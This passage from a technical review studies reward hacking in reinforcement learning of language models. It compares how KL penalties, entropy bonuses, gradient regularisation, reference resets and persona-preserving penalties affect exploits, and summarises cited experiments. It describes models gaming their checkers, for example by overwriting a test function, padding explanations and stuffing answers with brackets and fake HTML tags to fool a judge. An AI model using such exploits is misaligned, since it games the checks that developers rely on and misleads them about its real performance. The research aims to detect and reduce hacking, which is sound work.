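| AER | 51.1% | 55.4% | 76.0% |

The last column counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. AER's lead over plain GRPO is large, but its lead over Clip-Cov is at most one percentage point. For each method, the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, one of the four tests, so all the methods' scores are probably slightly too high. A tuned fixed coefficient also beat plain GRPO, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.5% to 23.4%, while full AER reached 31.4%.

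The AER experiments used mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and reported accuracy, so nobody has measured hacking under AER. Its design suggests that it could help an exploit start without ever holding it back, because g counts any answer the checker accepts, including exploits. The bonus is largest when every rollout fails, which is also when an exploit has the least competition from honest solutions. As the exploit spreads, g rises, and once g passes 20% the bonus on that prompt is zero. In the two-outcome model, an ordinary bonus would begin to resist the exploit at 50%, but AER's would already be off. The most accurate version tested, with ρ = 0, applies the bonus only to groups in which nothing passed, so a single successful exploit would switch it off for that group.

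Petrenko and colleagues designed another adaptive method, REPO, which changes the advantages to keep entropy near a target. Their results are also for accuracy, so the same question remains open. Researchers could answer it in a coding environment with a known loophole, such as the Qwen one. They would need to record when the first exploits appear as well as the final hack rate, because an adaptive bonus could bring the first exploits forward without changing the final rate.

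## Do these settings speed hacking more than honest learning?

Most experiments cannot show whether these settings speed hacking more than honest learning, because they compare runs after the same number of steps. A setting that slows all learning also delays hacking, so at a fixed step it looks the same as one that specifically slows hacking. A few researchers have measured honest accuracy with and without a KL penalty while a model learned to fool its checker or judge. An ordinary penalty limited the damage but also tended to hold back honest learning, and two less common forms of regularisation did better. Almost nobody has measured hacking and honest learning together while varying the clipping bounds, entropy bonus or number of updates per batch.

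### Comparing runs at equal progress

Suppose a setting did nothing except halve the size of every update. In the two-outcome model, take an exploit that starts at 0.1% of answers and reaches 50% at step 100 without the setting. With the setting, it would be at only about 0.2% at step 100 and would reach 50% at step 200. Someone who compared the two runs at step 100 would see a 250-fold reduction in hacking, although both models pass through the same stages in the same order. (These figures are arithmetic.)

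If a setting halved the speed at which a model learned both hacks and honest solutions, a developer who wanted the usual accuracy would have to train for twice as long, and by then the model would hack as often as it would have without the setting. A setting therefore slows hacking more than honest learning only if it lowers the hack rate at the same level of honest accuracy.

The training reward is a poor measure of progress because exploits raise it too. If V is the pass rate and s is the share of accepted answers that are exploits, honest accuracy is V(1 − s). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses this relation to show that correctness falls while reward rises when the loss from a growing s outweighs the gain from a growing V. For example, if the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the exploits' share rises from 20% to 40%, honest accuracy falls from 48% to 42%. Researchers therefore need hidden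 tests that the model cannot tamper with.

Comparing runs at the same honest accuracy stops working once accuracy levels off, because many training steps then have the same accuracy. Researchers could instead record how long the model takes to reach a chosen accuracy and how long the exploit takes to become common. A setting that slows all learning equally increases both times by the same factor, while one that mainly slows hacking increases the exploit's time by a larger factor.

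*Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) tests whether replaying stored rollouts delays entropy collapse or only slows training. The method stores groups of rollouts and reuses those that the model can still learn from, provided the current model has not moved too far from the one that wrote them. To compare runs from the same training score, Park and Chang measured the delay between the point where each run first reached a score of 0.40 and the point where its entropy fell to 0.03 and stayed low. The table gives these delays on the paper's own scale of training progress.

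| Rollout groups per step | From a score of 0.40 to low entropy | Time spent at low entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 fresh | 318 | 121 |
| 256 fresh, up to 128 replayed | 237 | 261 |
| 384 fresh | 207 | 180 |

The replay run reached a score of 0.40 earlier than the run with 384 fresh groups and still collapsed later, so slow learning does not explain the gap between them. But the run with 256 fresh groups and no replay took longest to collapse. It made only four mini-batch updates per step, while the other two made six, so the number of updates may explain part of the pattern. With one run per recipe, the difference between 237 and 207 could also be due to chance.

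The same design would work for hacking if researchers replaced the training score with honest accuracy on hidden tests and counted the steps until the exploit became common. UK AISI could not have done this in its sweep of KL weights, because its models could solve almost none of the problems honestly, leaving little honest progress to match on.

### What a setting can guarantee

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no setting of this kind can guarantee that hacking slows more than honest learning. The proof covers any rule that adjusts training using only what the run produces (the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts, and the model's probabilities and gradients). If a checker accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, the A answers could be correct and the B answers exploits, or the reverse. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the training run is identical. An adjustment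 that reduces B without reducing A therefore removes exploits in the first case and correct answers in the second. The paper gives regularisation as an example, and the same reasoning covers the clip bounds and the number of updates.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible checker, but a setting can still be selective in practice if exploits differ from honest solutions in a way the training algorithm responds to. Many exploits are short, start out rare and work on many prompts, but honest solutions can share those features. For example, a new honest method is also rare at first, which is why DAPO raises the upper clip bound.

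The paper also analyses how honest learning can carry over into hacking. It splits the growth of the exploits' share into two parts. The first is never negative and grows with the share, because a more common exploit contributes more to the gradient. The second can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that move the model from failed answers towards correct ones also favour exploits over correct answers. For instance, a model that learns to write well-formed Python functions may also get better at writing a fake test function. In that case, any setting that speeds honest learning would speed hacking too.

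To get round the limit, the researchers add information from outside the run. Someone labels which answers in a sample of accepted ones are correct, and the trainer uses those labels to correct the update. In their tests, including one on a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the checker's push towards errors.

### Is hacking inherited or amplified?

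Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds to the hacking that the starting model would already do. If a model inherits its mix of exploits and honest solutions from the starting model, a setting that speeds training should speed up both equally, and a developer would do better to reduce hacking in the starting model. If training changes the mix, the settings could speed up one more than the other.

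Li and colleagues list studies on both sides. For inheritance, they cite Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who found that models trained with up to 20% noise in the checker's verdicts scored within one point of models trained on clean verdicts. Rad and colleagues (2026) concluded that such noise changes how long training takes but not its end result, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Chuyifei Zhang (2026) compared leaky and hardened test suites in a preregistered experiment. The results suggested that the starting model already wrote the same wrong programs as the trained model.

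In the *Countdown-Code* experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, fine-tuning data containing about 1% hacks led to hacking in nearly every answer. Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic checker errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate. Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles that ask for a general rule behind some labelled examples. The models often skipped the rule and listed each example's label, which the checker accepted.

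Some of this disagreement probably comes from the kind of error each team studied. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random, its errors mostly add noise because they give the model nothing consistent to learn. But a checker that accepts every overwritten test function rewards the same action each time the model takes it.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several kinds of checker error in one task. A model cites the features of a request that explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked it. A program can identify exactly which features determined the decision, so the researchers could compute the true reward for every explanation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the true reward, and repeated the training against seven kinds of faulty checker while still recording the true reward.

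The model's true score started at 0.731, and training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations with extra features, which raised this checker's score to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another checker tested only whether the model had named the right decision. Almost from the start, every answer passed, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the true score ended at 0.714. Random errors weakened learning, but checkers that still ranked answers in roughly the right order did no harm.

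The control run with the exact reward helps in judging settings that slow learning. Both models trained with faulty checkers scored well below the control, but only the one that padded its explanations was hacking. The other, trained on the decision alone, had stopped learning, which could also happen if a setting restrained training too strongly. In ten further runs, the checker that rewarded padding always lowered the true score relative to the control, though the size of the loss varied too much to predict. The researchers did not vary the settings, so their results concern only the checker.

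### Wrong answers that few or many questions accept

Li and colleagues built their multiplication task to find out what determines whether inheritance or amplification occurs. Each of its 64 questions has 100 possible answers, the strings from "00" to "99". The checker accepts the correct answer and one planted wrong answer per question, so its error rate is always the same. They vary the number of questions that share the same wrong answer, from one to all 64.

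A short calculation shows why this number matters. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every question, and a fraction u of the questions accept it. With a pass rate of V, the wrong answer's advantage is 1 − V on questions that accept it and −V on the others. Averaged over all the questions, that is

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

Because the questions share the model's parameters, these pushes add up. The wrong answer becomes more likely if the fraction of questions that accept it is larger than the pass rate, and less likely if it is smaller. The pass rate in the experiment started at about 47.5%, so a wrong answer that 60% of questions accept would become more likely at first, then less likely once the pass rate rose above 60%. Only an answer that every question accepts never gets pushed down.

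The calculation is only a rough guide. Li and colleagues checked a version of it against the exact gradient, and it predicted the direction of the push on 53% of the individual questions, which is about chance. A fuller version, which accounts for how often the model gives the wrong answer on each question, was right on 70%. Effects that neither version includes were about as large as the one they describe.

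Final accuracy followed the expected order, from 97.4% when each question had its own wrong answer to 84.0% when all 64 questions accepted the same one. The researchers then gave every question its own copy of the model, so that training on one question could not affect another. Accuracy then stayed at about 96% regardless of how many questions shared a wrong answer. This is strong evidence that shared parameters cause the effect, at least in this small model.

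The starting model still matters because it affects which questions get wrong answers. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the model to give each planted answer mainly on the questions where it was accepted, so training on the other questions did less to suppress it. When the researchers started from a model that gave the wrong answer about equally often on every question, training suppressed that answer unless it was accepted on all 64 questions.

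Li and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile the two sides of the dispute, because the gaps in Zhang's test suites differ from task to task, while rewriting the test file works on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. They present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the relevant quantities in a large language model. Zhang's results also don't fit it exactly. The hacks stayed about as common as before, but they would have declined if they had followed the pattern in the multiplication task.

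### When a faster run learns something different

The learning rate determined whether hacking grew or shrank in this task. The table shows the average change during training, over ten runs, in the planted answers' share of accepted answers, in percentage points. It leaves out two configurations in which training broke down.

| Training method | Learning rate | Each question has its own wrong answer | All 64 share one wrong answer |
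|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.0003 | −10 | −5 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.01 | +21 | +87 |
| GRPO with sampled groups | 0.0003 | −10 | −3 |
| GRPO with sampled groups | 0.001 | −10 | +62 |
| GRPO with sampled groups | 0.003 | −8 | +87 |
| Exact gradient, plain gradient steps | 0.3 | −8 | +87 |
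| Exact gradient, plain gradient steps | 1 | +15 | +77 |

When all questions shared a wrong answer, all four Adam runs ended with a pass rate of at least 99.7%, so they had made equal progress by the measure a developer would normally watch. But the share of planted answers fell by 5 points at the lowest learning rate and rose by 87 points at the highest. The larger steps therefore changed which solution the model settled on, as well as making hacking happen sooner.

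Part of this effect comes from Adam rather than from parameters shared between questions. In a control model with separate parameters for each question, the planted answers' share also rose by up to 16 points at high learning rates under Adam, but fell slightly under plain gradient steps.

A looser clip or more updates per batch also lets a model move further on each batch, so either might act like a higher learning rate and favour exploits that work everywhere. This is an inference that Li and colleagues' GRPO runs did not test, since they used one update per batch and no clip.

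The KL penalty test used the exact KL(π‖π_ref), not GRPO's approximation. When each question had its own wrong answer, a β of 0.3 eliminated the entire 10-point reduction in the planted answers' share, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The planted answers that the penalty preserved account for roughly two thirds of that loss (10 of 15.7 points). The rest comes from failures that remained because, at this strength, the penalty lets training multiply the odds of an accepted answer by at most about 28.

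The penalty therefore protected exploits that training would otherwise have removed. Li and colleagues point out that keeping the starting model's mix of accepted answers helps only if training would have produced a worse one. Training would do so when an exploit works on every prompt, especially at a high learning rate. A weight of 0.3 is also far above the 0.01 or less used in most current recipes, so the accuracy loss in ordinary training would be smaller.

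Repairing the checker can matter more than any of these choices. The researchers started from a model with both kinds of planted error, one shared by all questions and one specific to each. They tested two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the shared error left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the question-specific errors left it with 90.9%. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The pass rate stayed above 97% after both repairs, so it did not reveal the difference.

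### Honest accuracy with and without a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues measured how a KL penalty affects the accuracy of real language models. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one and added a small reward for formatting. The other was a language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

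| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the models learned to exploit the judge. The smaller model filled its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The larger model's accuracy ended at 1.9%, far below where it started. With the KL penalty, its accuracy reached 55.5%, so the penalty prevented most of the damage.

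With the rule as the reward, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points, several times the variation between its three runs, but made almost no difference to the larger model. A developer therefore can't judge a KL penalty only from a task with a reliable checker, where the penalty can only slow learning, or only from a task with a weak checker, where anything that limits change looks good.

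Even with the penalty, the larger model scored 17 points lower when the judge supplied the reward than when the rule did. The experiment also doesn't show whether the penalty held back hacking specifically, because the table gives final accuracy, not the hack rate at matched accuracy. The researchers repeated only the 0.5-billion-parameter runs. The gap between 1.9% and 55.5% is too large to be a minor fluctuation, but one pair of runs can't show how often a model collapses without the penalty.

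### Gradient regularisation

The method that did best in the table penalises the size of the gradient instead of the distance from a reference model. If J(θ) is the average reward from the checker or judge, the model maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where γ sets the strength. The gradient is large where a small change in the parameters changes the reward a lot, so the penalty steers training towards flat regions. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward. A wrong answer with a particular arrangement of brackets may get full marks while a nearly identical one gets none, whereas the true quality of the two answers is the same. Flat regions should therefore be places where the reward is more accurate.

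To apply the penalty, the trainer computes the ordinary gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same rollouts. It divides the difference between the two gradients by the distance to estimate how quickly the gradient is changing, then uses that estimate to adjust the update. In one setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the rollouts.

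In the runs with the judge, the gradient grew just as the hacking began, which supports the argument. The proof applies less directly to the experiments, because it assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. The researchers also warn that the method could favour a wrong solution in a flat region, though they know of no reward that has one and did not see the problem in their tests.

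An overwritten test function may be such a case. Every empty `run_tests()` passes, whatever else the answer contains, so small changes to the answer don't lose the reward. Once every rollout uses the exploit, they all get the same reward and the gradient is zero. The two-outcome model shows the same problem. Adding the gradient penalty changes the push on the exploit's log-odds to

$$\Delta z=k\,q(1-q)\,\big[1-2\gamma\,q(1-q)(1-2q)\big]$$

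While the exploit is rare, the bracket is close to 1 and the penalty hardly slows it. The penalty slows the exploit most when it appears in about 21% of answers, and speeds it up above 50%. A γ above about 5.2 would stop the exploit before it reached 21%, but the same formula applies to an honest solution that depends on one token. These figures come from the simplified model, and a real model's gradient covers millions of parameters at once. The method may therefore have an advantage over a KL penalty only with judges that a model fools with fragile tricks. Testing the method in the Qwen coding environment would settle this.

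Gradient regularisation also helped when the reward was an accurate rule. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with it and 54.8% without. After step 250, the unregularised model kept improving on the easiest fifth of the problems but got slightly worse on the hardest fifth. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. It doesn't meet this reference's definition, because the rule accepted only correct answers, but it is another case in which the average reward doesn't show what the model has stopped learning.

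### Resetting the reference model

Periodically replacing the reference model with the current one is a less direct way to regularise the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues show that these resets do more than weaken the penalty, which is the only effect the formula for the optimum predicts. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model for training and a stronger one to stand in for the true reward. No fixed value of β matched the results with resets.

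They attribute the difference to how the gradient changes between resets. It grows sharply after each reset, then shrinks once the reward has levelled off. As it shrinks, the reward model scores the current model's answers more accurately, which gives the next round a better starting point. The benefit depends on continuing to train long after the reward stops improving.

With resets, the summaries from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty. Resets also improved results for two of the other three models, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same either way. In general instruction following, resets were no better than a fixed penalty at two of three model sizes, and gradient regularisation beat both at all three sizes.

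None of the reset experiments used a programmatic checker, and the GSM8K runs did not include resets. A learned reward model's errors vary from answer to answer, so the policy can move to a region where the reward model is more accurate. An exploit such as overwriting a test function earns the same reward wherever the policy is, so for that kind of exploit, the formula's prediction that resets loosen the restraint is probably a better guide than the reset experiments.

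### A penalty that applies under another prompt

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of hacking and honest accuracy. It uses the coding environment from *Steering RL Training*, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that tests its code. Its theory is that a language model has a default persona, the way it behaves when no system prompt tells it otherwise, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt, so a habit that training builds into the default persona spreads widely.

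They therefore trained the model under a system prompt that assigned it the role of a programmer, and applied a KL penalty only to what it would write under the default prompt. They call this persona-preserving regularisation. The comparison runs used no penalty, an ordinary KL penalty on the training answers with the same weight of 0.05, or inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt encourages hacking during training so that the model associates hacking with that prompt. The researchers then tested every model under four system prompts. I calculated the averages in the table from their results.

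| Method | Accuracy under the training prompt | Average accuracy over four prompts | Hack rate across the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4% | 44.0% | 42% to 55% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 39.1% | 23% to 45% |
| Penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt, and the model kept less than a fifth of the average gain from training. A penalty that slowed all learning would produce the same result, because a model that has barely changed has had little chance to pick up an exploit. The penalty under the default prompt does much better on the equal-progress test. The model trained with it was about as accurate as the one trained without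 a penalty, but almost never hacked.

The accuracy figures are much less certain than the hack rates. The untrained model's four scores all match whole-number counts out of 150, so the test probably had 150 problems. A single score would then have a standard error of about 4 points, which is about as large as the accuracy gap between the two penalties. The paper's ranges for the two methods also overlap under most prompts. A drop in hacking from around 50% to nearly zero is far larger than the standard error.

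The success of the ordinary penalty is surprising because a β of 0.05 barely delays a one-token exploit in the two-outcome model, and UK AISI's models mostly learned to hack with penalties of similar strength. But UK AISI described the exploits in the prompt, while the models in this experiment had to find exploits themselves, and a penalty could postpone that discovery past the end of training. So a final hack rate of zero does not show whether the models would have learned to hack with longer training.

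Zhao and colleagues suggest that their penalty also works by preventing discovery. If the model is less inclined to hack in general, it samples fewer exploits for the reward to reinforce. Their supervised experiments support this. When the training examples demonstrated reward hacking directly, the penalty reduced the hacking rate on other prompts from 70% to 11%, but the model still hacked in 74% of answers under the training prompt. A model that already knows an exploit when reinforcement learning begins, like those in *Countdown-Code*, might therefore hack despite the penalty.

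The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the penalty applies. The formula for the default-prompt penalty compares the two models' full next-token probabilities, whereas the standard GRPO term uses only the sampled token. If the ordinary penalty used the GRPO term, the two penalties differed in form as well as in prompt. Giving them the same weight doesn't make them equally strong either, and a weaker ordinary penalty might have kept more of the accuracy. Running both over a range of weights would show which gives the lower hack rate at each level of accuracy.

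### When several settings change together

Comparing whole training recipes makes it hard to attribute a difference in hacking to any one setting. DAPO makes several changes to GRPO at once, so finding that models trained with DAPO hack sooner would not show which change was responsible.

DAPO skips prompts where all answers passed or all failed, which could produce such a result without favouring exploits. Suppose a model has no chance of solving 900 of 1,000 problems honestly and sometimes solves the other 100. At the starting hack rate in the Qwen environment, about 13 of the 900 groups of answers to the unsolvable problems would contain an exploit, so only about 113 groups would have mixed results. If the trainer replaces the other groups with mixed ones in the same proportions, each step contains nearly nine times as many groups with an exploit and nearly nine times as many with an honest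 solution. Hacking would start spreading quickly after fewer steps, but at about the same honest accuracy. This is arithmetic rather than a measured result, and an optimiser that rescales updates would reduce the speedup.

The effect of one setting can also depend on the others. For example, the effect of the upper clip bound depends on the number of updates per batch. A result from one training recipe may therefore not carry over to another.

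Developers also usually tune the learning rate and length of training separately for each recipe to get the highest score. In the multiplication task, changing the learning rate alone could reverse the direction of hacking, so any difference in hacking between tuned recipes with and without a KL penalty might come mainly from their learning rates. The starting model, the difficulty of the problems and the wording of the prompt can all have effects as large as those of the settings.

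An experiment could separate these effects by training the same starting model on the same problems with two values of each setting. The four settings give 16 combinations, so running each combination five times would take 80 runs, about a quarter of the number Deng and colleagues collected for their simulator. Recording the hack rate and hidden-test accuracy throughout every run would make it possible to compare the combinations at equal accuracy. Repeating a few combinations at other learning rates would show whether the ranking holds.
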